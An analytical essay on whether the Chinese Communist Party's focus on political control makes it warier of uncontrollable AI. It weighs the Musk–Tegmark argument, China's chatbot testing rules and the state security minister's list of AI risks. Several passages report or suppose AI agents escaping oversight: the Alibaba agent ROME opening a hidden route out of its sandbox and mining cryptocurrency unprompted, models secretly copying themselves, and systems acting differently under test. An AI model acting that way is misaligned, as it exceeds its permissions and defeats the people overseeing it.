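# Does the Chinese Communist Party's priority on control make it warier of uncontrollable AI?

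## The Party's idea of control and what it means for AI to escape control

The Chinese Communist Party ("the Party") has governed China since 1949. It directs the state, the army, the courts and the media, and it treats the survival of its own rule as the highest matter of national security. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives the Party better tools for watching and steering society, but it may in time produce systems that nobody can control. Some observers argue that because the Party puts its own rule first, it has special reason to fear such systems, a claim known as the control argument. Others reply that the same priority pushes the Party to race for powerful AI, or that secrecy would keep its leaders from seeing the danger in time.

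"Control" has two meanings in this debate. Political control is the Party's power over people, organisations and information. Control over AI is the ability of people, whoever they are, to direct a system and stop it.

### How the Party rules

China is a Leninist "party-state", in the phrase of the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). The Party makes decisions and the government carries them out. About 100 million people, roughly 7% of the population, are Party members. Above them are a Central Committee of 205, then a Political Bureau (Politburo) of 23, and at the top the Politburo's seven-man Standing Committee. Xi Jinping has held the highest post, general secretary, since 2012. He also chairs the commission that commands the army, which formally serves the Party rather than the country. By April 2026, his purge of senior officers had left only one uniformed member actively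 serving under him on that commission. *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (Pak, 2026) reports that observers widely expect him to seek a fourth term in 2027.

The Party extends its control through organisations that run alongside the official ones. A city's Party secretary outranks its mayor, and the same is true down to small towns. Most ministers also head their ministry's Party committee, according to an earlier *China Primer* (Lawrence, 2024). A single Party commission oversees the courts, the prosecutors, the police and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which handles intelligence and secret policing. Companies, including private and foreign-owned ones, must also have Party committees, according to Wikipedia's *Politics of China*. During a crackdown on the technology industry that began in 2020, state bodies also took board seats in some of the largest firms,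 according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025).

Chinese censorship is less total than outsiders often suppose. The authorities block many foreign websites and make domestic platforms police their own users, yet scandals over corruption, food safety or medical malpractice still regularly cause national uproar. *Shooting the Suns*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, argues that the censors mainly want to stop such moments from becoming a lasting memory of resistance, and have never aimed for silence. It says citizens may complain within limits but are firmly barred from forming independent organisations that could act together outside the Party's reach. The essay traces this policy to 1989, when mass protests nearly brought the Party down, and to the Soviet collapse, from which Chinese leaders learned to find grievances early, before anyone could organise around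 them.

If that is right, the Party worries most about an actor that has means of its own and does not take orders, and it worries about critical speech mainly because it could lead to one. The control argument extends the worry about such actors to AI.

### Political security and the holistic approach

The Party calls the safety of its rule "political security", which covers its hold on power, the socialist system and the official ideology. In an April 2024 article for the Party's main theoretical journal, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called political security the "lifeline" of national security and put it ahead of every other kind (Chen, in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*). He also told his ministry to keep all kinds of risk from spreading into the political field. By that logic, a bank run or an epidemic becomes a political security problem once it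 might weaken the Party's standing, and an AI failure could become one too.

Political security belongs to a wider doctrine, the "holistic approach to national security", which Xi set out in April 2014 at the first meeting of the National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs. *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (Xi, 2025) reprints a summary of the speech, in which Xi called the people's security the "ultimate goal" and political security the "fundamental task". The doctrine holds that the people's security and the Party's form an organic unity, so officially the two do not conflict. A second speech, from 2017, describes Party leadership as fundamental to national security. The eleven fields of security that Xi listed in 2014, from territory to nuclear matters, did not yet include AI.

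Officials can quote the holistic approach to argue for either slowing AI down or speeding it up. Xi called security the precondition of development, but he also called development the foundation of security, and Chen treats home-grown technology as a support for both.

AI joined the top leadership's security agenda on 30 May 2023, when Xi chaired the National Security Commission's first meeting since the 2022 Party congress. The official readout, Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), reported a call to protect political security and, in the same sentence, to improve the "security governance" of AI and internet data. Those present also approved a plan for a system for risk monitoring and early warning, and spoke of preparing for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios". Bishop (2023), in *National Security Commission meets*, a newsletter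 on Chinese politics, read the Chinese version as a further sign that security was taking priority over economics.

The meeting is good evidence that the leadership links AI with political security, but weak evidence of any particular fear about AI, including that it might escape control. The Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) reported the meeting alongside a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction, which hundreds of scientists and executives, mostly outside China, published the same day. But Xinhua did not report which danger the leaders had in mind. Its sentence put AI next to internet data, and could refer to leaked state records or fabricated news at least as easily as to a system that escapes its operators.

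### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control over AI means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Published definitions differ mainly in how strict they are. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first International AI Safety Report, a survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, is stricter: systems must come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

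A small Chinese case suggests how loss of control might begin. In a paper that became news in March 2026, a research team affiliated with the technology company Alibaba described training ROME, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools). Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reported that it had also opened a hidden route from its closed test environment to the wider internet. ROME met the first half of the definition by acting outside oversight, but not the second, because alarms went off and the team stopped it. It would have been a full loss of control if there had been no alarm, or if the team had been unable to act on one.

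Three other kinds of harm are easy to confuse with this one.

Misuse is harm that people do using AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) documents criminals using AI to generate material for scams and blackmail. The system does what its user wants, so the police need only find the user. Whether a given use is misuse can depend on who is judging. The Associated Press has described how Chinese authorities use face, voice and gait recognition to identify and detain dissenters and members of Muslim minorities. Critics abroad call that a grave abuse, while the Party sees the technology working as intended. On either view, the authorities control the system.

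Chinese measures against the misuse of AI can look like measures against runaway AI. Since January 2023, for example, anyone using a Chinese deepfake service has had to register under a real name. That helps the police trace a forger, but it would do nothing about a system that acts on its own.

An ordinary malfunction is a failure that people can see, halt and repair. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred driverless taxis run by Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company, froze at the same time in Wuhan. Some stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). The police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had stopped, and staff could go out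 and deal with them. Bengio and colleagues also class loss of control as a malfunction, but separately from unreliability. The difference is whether people can still correct what has gone wrong.

AI can cause job losses while working well and remaining under human control. For example, an illustrator just out of college may not find a first job because a studio now uses an image generator. Bengio and colleagues found early signs that total employment may hold up while demand for beginners in creative work falls, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The Party has its own reasons to worry about unemployment. When youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, in a slump not caused by AI, the government stopped publishing the figure for a time. Mass unemployment from AI could therefore threaten political security without any system escaping control.

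Either kind of control can also be lost without the other. If a student in Chengdu runs an uncensored model on a laptop, the Party loses some political control, but the student can still shut the model down, so no one has lost control of the AI. If an agent inside a state bank begins copying itself and its operators cannot shut it down, they have immediately lost control of the AI, even though this does not help any dissident. The control argument holds only if the Party fears the second case, and evidence that it fears the first does not show this.

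### Chinese AI in late 2026

As of December 2026, Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their best systems are some months behind the best American ones, and China has much less computing power. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, openly trying to slow China's progress. China's view of itself changed in early 2025, when DeepSeek, then a little-known company, released a model close to the leading American ones.

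Singer and Sheehan find a cycle in the policy that followed each such shift. Chinese leaders loosen the rules when they think the country is behind and needs to catch up, and tighten them when they feel strong. If so, officials may change how strict the rules are without becoming more or less worried about AI.

The Politburo held a study session on AI development and supervision in April 2025 (Xinhua 2025). Below it, the main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began by managing online content and has since issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Its first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, would have required companies to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate. Companies and scholars objected, and the version issued in July was milder. The MSS approaches AI as a matter of espionage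 and subversion, and Chen's article lists AI with biology and data among the newer risks to control.

Leading companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek depend on the goodwill of officials, but officials also listen to them, as the 2023 rules show. Scientists have influence too, since the Party has long let scholars shape policy in private while limiting what they may organise in public. Two of the best known, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, served as senior advisers to Bengio and colleagues, so they at least know the case for worrying about loss of control at first hand.

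### Two readings of "warier"

Does the Party's priority on control make it warier of uncontrollable AI? The answer depends on what one compares the Party with.

One comparison is between the Party and a hypothetical ruling party with the same economy and the same rivalry with the United States, but less attached to its monopoly on power. Because nobody can observe such a party, the evidence has to be indirect, such as the reasons officials give, or precautions that go further than misuse and ordinary accidents would explain.

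The other comparison is with the US government, where the evidence is plentiful but hard to interpret. A few weeks after the Wuhan failure, Beijing suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left a fleet of 800 to 1,000 robotaxis from the American company Waymo blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency vehicles, but no federal regulation followed. China's stricter response may not reflect greater wariness of AI. The Party dislikes public disorder such as blocked roads for reasons unrelated to AI, and Chinese regulators can halt permits by order, whereas the United States has no federal law on the safety of such vehicles. The result of the comparison could also change with a new US president, even if nothing changed in Beijing. President Trump signed an order in 2025 meant to override state AI rules and promised that America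 would win the AI race, but a later president could hold other views.

Either reading can be true without the other. The priority on control might make the Party more careful than it would otherwise be and still leave it less careful than Washington. The Party could also be more careful than Washington for a different reason, for instance because a country that is behind loses less by developing frontier AI slowly.

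## Why a party that puts control first might fear uncontrollable AI

### Where the argument came from

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a plan to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. Craig Addison, a news editor in Hong Kong, later suggested that the Party might regret succeeding. His South China Morning Post column, *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, was about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Addison noted that Chinese censors routinely ban supernatural stories, which he thought suggest powerful forces the Party cannot control. He also recalled that a Chinese web platform withdrew a chatbot after it told a user that the "Chinese dream" was to live in America. He reasoned that a party that could not tolerate this from a chatbot would have far more trouble with a machine that saw the cleverest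 humans as humans see apes.

Addison thought Beijing still had to compete, even at the risk of releasing something it could not control, because the Americans, the Russians and others were in the same race. His early version of the control argument thus already included the main objection to it. He also thought that the first country to build a superintelligence might keep it locked up for fear of losing control, and that a totalitarian government would be more likely to do so than a company such as Google. But a locked-up system would be of limited use against a rival's, so the Party would in effect let the runner-up win.

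Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, brought the argument to a much larger audience in July 2023, when he talked with two members of the US Congress in a live audio broadcast on Twitter. He said that on a recent trip to China he had warned senior leaders that a superintelligence could usurp the Party's power, according to Butts's *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*. Musk thought that the warning had "resonated" and that Beijing was taking action on regulation. But Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, feared that Chinese leaders would not slow down even if they took the warning seriously, and that Xi would use AI to cement "totalitarian control", according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*.

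In late 2024 Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has called for a pause in advanced AI development, used the story in an argument about strategy. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) called the contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do almost all mental work at least as well as people) a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he argued that both sides lose this race as soon as either one builds AGI, because people are closer to building it than to controlling it.

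In a CNBC interview preserved as Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, Tegmark said Musk had told Chinese officials that if anyone built AGI, the superintelligence, not the Party, would control China. By his account, the officials reacted strongly, some had never thought about it, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. Tegmark concluded that Beijing would have an incentive not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist".

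Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing the argument that America cannot slow AI development because China will not. If Tegmark is right, China would not need to be persuaded to slow down.

### The dates of Musk's visit and of China's rules

The story implies that Musk's warning produced the rules, and comparing the dates can test this. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) reconstructs his itinerary from official readouts and social media. Sheehan's *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) lists when the earlier rules and the draft came out. The CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the official Chinese text of the final measures on generative AI, gives the day the agency approved them.

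| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms |
| 25 November 2022 | Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content |
| 11 April 2023 | CAC publishes draft measures on generative AI |
| 23 May 2023 | A CAC leadership meeting approves the final measures |
| 30 May 2023 | Musk lands in Beijing |
| 1 June 2023 | Musk flies home from Shanghai |
| 10 July 2023 | CAC and six other agencies sign the final measures |
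| 13 July 2023 | CAC publishes them, the day after Musk's broadcast |

China had two binding sets of AI rules before the measures. The draft measures appeared seven weeks before Musk landed, and the CAC approved the final version one week before, though the public did not see it until six weeks after he left. Tegmark placed the meeting in "early 2023", and a March meeting would fit the April draft, but Musk said he gave the warning on his May trip.

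Sheehan's simpler explanation for the draft is that officials were responding to the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, which came out five days after the deepfake rules. AI was also on the top leadership's agenda independently of Musk. Xi and his colleagues discussed it at a National Security Commission meeting on 30 May, the day Musk's jet landed.

Nothing in the final text suggests that Musk's remark influenced it, although the wording could still have changed between 23 May and 10 July because six other agencies had to agree to it. The final version was milder than the draft and mainly concerned what chatbots may say to the public. Its second article exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The rules would therefore not have covered a laboratory that built a superintelligence on its own servers, and officials frightened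 by Musk's scenario would have had little reason to leave that gap.

The conversation may well have happened. Musk met the foreign, commerce and technology ministers, and Reuters reported that he also saw Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier. But the account of the officials' reaction comes from Musk, who had reason to think well of his hosts. His Shanghai factory had built more than half of the Teslas sold the year before, and he acknowledged in the July broadcast that he had "some vested interest in China". The Chinese foreign ministry was not immediately available for comment when CNBC asked about the anecdote.

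One detail in Tegmark's version counts against the argument. If some senior officials had never considered the danger until a carmaker described it to them, then as late as 2023 the Party's priority on control had not made them fear uncontrollable AI.

### The argument in five premises

Without the Musk story, the case rests on incentives. It needs five premises:

1. The Party ranks keeping power above its other aims.
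2. AI that nobody can control would threaten that power.
3. The Party's leaders see this threat.
4. They would give up an advantage, economic or military, to avoid it.
5. They could make Chinese companies comply.

If all five premises hold, the Party will try to keep uncontrollable AI from being built in China, and will succeed at least with its own companies. Tegmark moves almost directly from the first two premises to that conclusion, but any of the other three could be false even if the first two are true. Leaders who saw the danger and were ready to make sacrifices for safety would still not get it if a company in Hangzhou trained a dangerous system without telling them. If each premise has a four-in-five chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about one in three.

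Even together, the premises do not show that the Party is *warier*, because they compare it with nobody.

### Whether the Party puts power first

People who disagree about the rest of the argument tend to agree that the Party puts control first. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control, and Gallagher's fear of "totalitarian control" starts from a similar view of Xi. Official rankings and spending also suggest this priority. In 2024, Chen put political security ahead of every other kind, and the Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) reported that China spent more on police and security personnel than on its military.

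A party can put its power first and still take risks with it, so it is less clear what follows from the premise. In the same CNBC piece, Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, replied to Tegmark that she would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule, because people had made similar predictions about the internet and all of them had proved false. The Party let the internet in and then built the means to censor it. Schaefer expects China to treat AGI similarly, trying to dominate the technology while limiting what it may do at home.

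A priority on control also gives the party a reason to race to build AI. The more a party cares about power, the more it will fear AI that disobeys and want AI that obeys. It may also fear that a stronger America would endanger its rule. If so, its choice depends on which of the two dangers it thinks is greater.

### Whether uncontrollable AI would threaten that power

In the extreme case, the second premise is almost true by definition, because no government could count on staying in charge if nobody could correct or stop a superintelligence. Tegmark quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control".

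Losing control of a weaker AI system often doesn't threaten the Party. When ROME, the Alibaba agent, tried to mine cryptocurrency, it caused its developers some trouble but posed no danger to the Party. A thousand such agents loose in a payment network could cause a run on the banks, which might. So uncontrollable AI threatens the Party only above some level of capability or damage, and people can disagree about where that level lies.

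The bigger disagreement is over whether AGI would be uncontrollable. Tegmark expects that it will be if anyone builds it soon, while Schaefer's forecast assumes that the Chinese state will be able to set limits on it. Officials who share her assumption could accept the second premise and still build AGI, because they would not believe that they were building the kind of system it describes. Policy therefore depends on how hard Chinese leaders think AI is to control, which cannot be inferred from their love of power.

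A superintelligence built in California could unseat the Party as easily as one built in Beijing, so restraint at home would remove only part of the threat. Tegmark's answer, given at a technology conference and reported in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024), is that the United States and China would each impose safety standards on their own companies, then start to worry about North Korea, and finally press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium.

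### A threat to every government

Musk's and Tegmark's versions of the argument apply to governments in general. Musk explained the officials' reaction by saying that "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". Tegmark said at the conference that China's leaders "like their power" and that "the US wants to keep its power" as well.

If this is the whole reason, the Party's priority on control adds nothing, because the second premise would be just as true of the French government. The argument would then show that every government ought to be wary of uncontrollable AI, but not that the Party is warier than the US government, or warier than it would be if it cared less about its monopoly on power.

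One possible answer to this objection is that the Party has more to lose than elected politicians do. An American president leaves after eight years at most, and both of the main American parties are used to losing elections, while the Chinese Communist Party intends to govern indefinitely. If an AI killed everyone, the Party would lose no more than anyone else. The difference would matter if machines gradually took over running the economy and the army while people went on living comfortably. Some elected politicians might accept that, and some of their voters might prefer it, but it would be a disaster for the Party.

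Such an outcome is only one of the things people mean by loss of control, however. The Party as an institution has a longer time horizon than Xi, who is in his seventies and may care about the Party's rule in 2060 little more than a president cares about a successor's term. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has also suggested that an AI could take control of a dictatorship by manipulating a single person.

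### Alarm at small things

The strongest reply is that the Party becomes alarmed sooner than most governments. Most governments tolerate much that they do not direct, such as churches, unions, hostile newspapers and clubs, but the Party treats even small examples of uncontrolled organisation or speech as dangerous. MIT Technology Review's newsletter on Musk's trip describes two examples from the same few days, neither of which could have brought the Party down. In Hong Kong, police took away people who tried to bring out candles on the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen killings, and on the mainland the few remaining support groups for LGBTQ people were closing under government pressure.

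The Party has reacted in the same way to software. Sheehan traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to a backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Algorithms chose what each user of its news apps saw, and the Party regarded this as a threat to its ability to set the agenda of public discussion. The feeds did what ByteDance wanted, which was to hold people's attention, and no dissident was behind them, but the Party was not choosing the news. The rules that followed in 2021 required platforms to manually adjust their lists of hot topics to reflect government priorities. Sheehan counts these among the world's first binding national rules on AI.

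This is better evidence for the control argument than anything in the Musk story, because the Party acted early against an automated system to protect its own control. It also supports both comparisons. A ruling party less concerned with its monopoly would probably have left the feeds alone, as most governments did at the time. And if loss of control begins with small incidents, a government that reacts to them should step in while the systems are still weak enough to stop.

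### Superintelligence or disorder

The reply assumes that the Party would react to AI that disobeys its operators as it reacts to crowds that disobey the Party. But the 2021 rules and the 2023 measures mainly address AI's effects on the public. The 2021 rules require companies to register algorithms that have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Registration does not depend on how capable a system is or how far it acts without its operators.

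If a chatbot popular with pensioners started recommending an unregistered prayer group, officials would probably hear of it within days and make the company fix it, which the company could easily do. If an unreleased research model copied itself to a second server and hid the copy, that would be a step towards loss of control, unlike the chatbot case. But an official watching for unrest would miss it, because the model would have no audience and would have mobilised nobody. The 2023 measures would not apply to it either.

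Chen, the minister of state security, gave a recent picture of what worries the Party's security officials in an essay of 13 September 2026. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, sets out his six risks in order:

- Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens political security.
- Hackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks.
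- Foreign spies collect data, and careless users leak it.
- Certain countries use their lead to keep AI technology from others.
- Opaque algorithms and automated decisions unsettle the way officials govern society.
- AI changes warfare.

In the first four risks, people or states do the harm, by using AI or by withholding it. Under the third, Chen mentions open-source AI agents, nicknamed "lobsters", that became popular in China in early 2026, and warns that outsiders could remotely take over the control these agents have of a user's device. Hijacking an agent in this way is a different problem from an agent escaping everyone's control. The fifth risk comes closer to that problem, since Chen says automated decisions make it hard to tell who is responsible.

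Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that the essay does not mention human extinction. She thinks Beijing's nightmare is that people will use AI to tear society apart. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a translator's account of the ministry's warning, likewise describes how mass-produced, persuasive, human-sounding text could threaten the Party's governing position. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports the essay alongside China's refusal to slow down.

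Fear of disorder can give the party a reason to build more AI rather than slow down, because AI can also find rumours and identify the people who spread them.

Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every AI incident or advance into a story about approaching AGI, while China's political leaders judge new evidence without assuming that AGI is approaching. If he is right, the Party's low threshold for alarm has had little bearing on superintelligence so far, because its leaders have mostly seen AI as a tool that people use. But they could come to see AI as an independent actor, the kind of actor the Party already fears most, and then they might react faster than most governments. The reply therefore depends on the third premise, that the leaders see the threat.

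There is some evidence that this has begun. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, ran a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, but also that the article does not call for a slowdown and that some may take it as the journal's own view. The article is good evidence that fear of superintelligence has reached the Party's press, but weaker evidence for the control argument, because it describes a danger to humanity that any government could fear. However, a Party journal would be unlikely to print a warning that AI might unseat the Party, even if Party leaders feared it.

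## What Chinese officials mean when they call AI controllable

Chinese officials were calling for controllable AI years before *Qiushi* printed its warning about an intelligence explosion. In 2019, a government expert committee included "safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) among its eight *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, and the phrase is now common in speeches, standards and newspaper articles. Most uses express something other than a fear that AI will escape its operators' control, so the phrase's frequency alone is not strong evidence for the control argument.

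### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, which is roughly protection from accidents, and security, which is protection from attackers. Readers can only infer from context which one an official means, and translators have to choose. In the official English text of its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China asked for AI that is more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". When internet and justice officials used much the same stock phrase two years later, China Daily (2025) translated it as "safe, reliable, and controllable". The National Security Commission's 2023 call for better "security governance" of AI could just as correctly be translated as a call for "safety governance".

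The word *anquan* also has several meanings within Chinese. The *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, uses it in a single sentence for the safety of AI, the security of networks and the security of data. *Embracing the Intelligent Transformation* (2026), a People's Daily Online article for national cybersecurity week, calls the condition of online content an important part of AI *anquan* and gives the example of Baidu software that reviews social media posts. A foreign reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation may therefore think of runaway systems when the author meant online content.

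### Four kinds of control

"Controllable" is no more precise. Chinese officials use it, and the ideas around it, for four different things.

Content control covers what AI says and what users do with it. For example, chatbots must uphold "core socialist values." Content control fails when a chatbot gives a student a frank account of the 1989 protests.

Company control is the state's power over the firms that build and run AI. Zhang Hongshi, the Party secretary of a provincial research academy, states the official position in *Speeding Up a Safe and Controllable System for AI Development* (2026), a People's Daily article. Zhang writes that companies bear the "main responsibility" for AI safety and must build safety assessments into their research and operations. Company control fails when a firm launches a product without telling the regulator.

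Supply-chain control means that no foreign government can cut China off from the chips and software that its AI needs. Officials call this *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Xi urged self-reliance in AI at the Politburo's study session in April 2025, and the Chinese readout includes a call for an "independent and controllable" base of hardware and software. The phrase is easy to mistranslate because *zizhu* is also the ordinary word for "autonomous", as in an autonomous weapon, but here it describes China rather than the AI.

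Human control is people's ability to direct and stop systems that act by themselves. Xi used the term in this sense in July 2026, when he said that AI must always remain under human control, and officials have since begun to apply the idea to AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Loss of control occurs when human control fails and nobody can restore it.

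Content control and company control are parts of the Party's political control over society, while supply-chain control concerns rival states. Only human control is about whether anyone can stop an AI system.

Zhang's article shows how easily the four meanings are mixed. Zhang lists risks of AI that include invented answers, abuse of data, deepfakes, malicious use and "system loss of control". The remedies include tools that trace where content came from, liability for companies, rules on market entry, registration of algorithms, and a human backstop for high-risk systems. Zhang puts all of this under *anquan kekong*. Someone who searched the Chinese press for "controllable" would count the article as evidence of concern about loss of control, though only a few sentences of it express that concern.

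### What a chatbot maker must do

Content control is the most developed of the four, and its main instrument is the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI. They make a company responsible for whatever its service generates and require that output uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, harmony, patriotism and honesty. These values are too broad to test a chatbot for, so in practice the requirement means avoiding a list of forbidden content.

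The national committee for cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, expanded that list into 31 risks in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Eight count as violations of core socialist values, beginning with incitement to subvert state power. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

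Under the 2024 text, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public goes through these steps:

1. It samples its training data and discards any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.
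4. It files its results with the CAC's provincial office. Officials try the model out for themselves before the CAC registers it.
5. After the launch it screens what users type. It must suspend the service for anyone who enters illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. If the model produces something illegal, the company has to stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

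The permitted questions include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot could not pass by refusing every question that mentions politics. The Party wants people to be able to ask about its system and get a suitable answer.

### What the tests measure

A pass shows that the company can shape its model's answers to a specification, and that the state can delay a launch until it does. Both abilities matter. A developer that could not get its model to refuse a question would be unlikely to get an agent to respect a limit.

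But the pass marks suit a product whose mistakes are easy to correct. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still go on sale, because the company can delete a bad answer and adjust the model afterwards. An AI agent takes many steps, and some of them, such as sending money or deleting files, are hard to undo. If an agent had a 5% chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, it would have about a 64% chance of breaking at least one rule over 20 steps.

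The test's question-and-answer format matters more than the numbers. A tester types questions from a list of 2,000 about subversion and discrimination and reads the answers. This would miss actions like those of ROME, the Alibaba agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency without anyone asking it about cryptocurrency. To catch such behaviour before release, testers would have to give a system tools and a long task in a closed environment, record everything it does, and then try to interrupt it. They would also have to consider whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

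In its general provisions, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. But it required no question bank or pass mark for these risks, so a company can register a chatbot without testing for any of them.

Content control might even work against human control. A company that trains its model to claim ignorance of the 1989 protests is training it to withhold from users something it has learned. This could make it harder for engineers to find out what a more capable system is withholding, though it is an open question whether such training makes a model less honest about other things.

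### The state security minister's six risks

Chen's September 2026 essay is a good case for examining what the officials who protect the Party mean by AI risk. It appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) carried Bloomberg's description of the essay as one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

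The essay opens with development. In Cowhig's translation, Chen first quotes Xi on the need to "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing AI. He then sets out Xi's thinking on AI in eight points. The first is that AI is a strategic industry. The second is that innovation is the primary driving force and security is the "baseline requirement".

The risks come next. The table follows the Chinese text that 金融界 reprinted, and its last column classifies each risk as misuse or by the kind of control at stake.

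| Chen's risk | What he describes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces mass-produce rumours with deepfakes and automated accounts | Misuse |
| Cyberattack | American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make it faster to find and exploit weaknesses | Misuse |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies mine Chinese data; Chinese users feed secrets to foreign AI products | Misuse |
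| Technological monopoly | Certain countries use blacklists, export controls and closed systems to hold others back | Supply-chain control |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions outrun the law | Company control |
| Warfare | Better algorithms bring command of the battlefield, as in the US and Israeli conflict with Iran | Misuse |

Four of the six are about misuse, one is about the supply chain, and one is about state control over the people who build and use AI, but none is about AI acting without human direction.

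Two of the entries could arguably be counted differently. Under cyberattack, Chen attributes the capability for fully automated attack and defence, and for AI fighting AI, to "some countries and organizations" (translated by Martin, 2026, in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Someone therefore still picks the target, even though the description sounds like machines acting alone.

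The social governance entry comes closer because it raises the question of responsibility for automated decisions. If a city's software wrongly cut off a pensioner's benefits, the software firm, the welfare bureau and the data supplier might all blame one another. Nobody may know who made the decision, but a clerk could still restore the payment. So at most one of the six risks touches on human control, and the problem there is unclear responsibility rather than a system that resists correction.

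China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen asked for stronger security reviews, a platform to supervise AI risks and give early warning, new laws, and more research into chips and basic software. He also wanted study of "AI development trends", which could include systems that act by themselves. The platform might help with runaway AI if it monitored what AI systems do, but much less if it monitored what people post.

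The outlook of Chen's ministry seems to have changed little since 2023. In November of that year, it published an article that named data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military risks, according to Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). All four have counterparts in the 2026 list, which puts political security first.

Chen's essay may not reflect the view of the whole leadership. He heads a ministry that hunts spies and subversives, so he would naturally list what they do. The day after the essay appeared, the CAC, China's internet regulator, published guidance that names loss of control as a core risk of AI. But Chen's role is also awkward for the control argument, which holds that the Party fears runaway AI because it guards its rule so closely. If so, one would expect the fear to be strongest in his ministry, whose main job is to guard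 that rule, rather than at the CAC.

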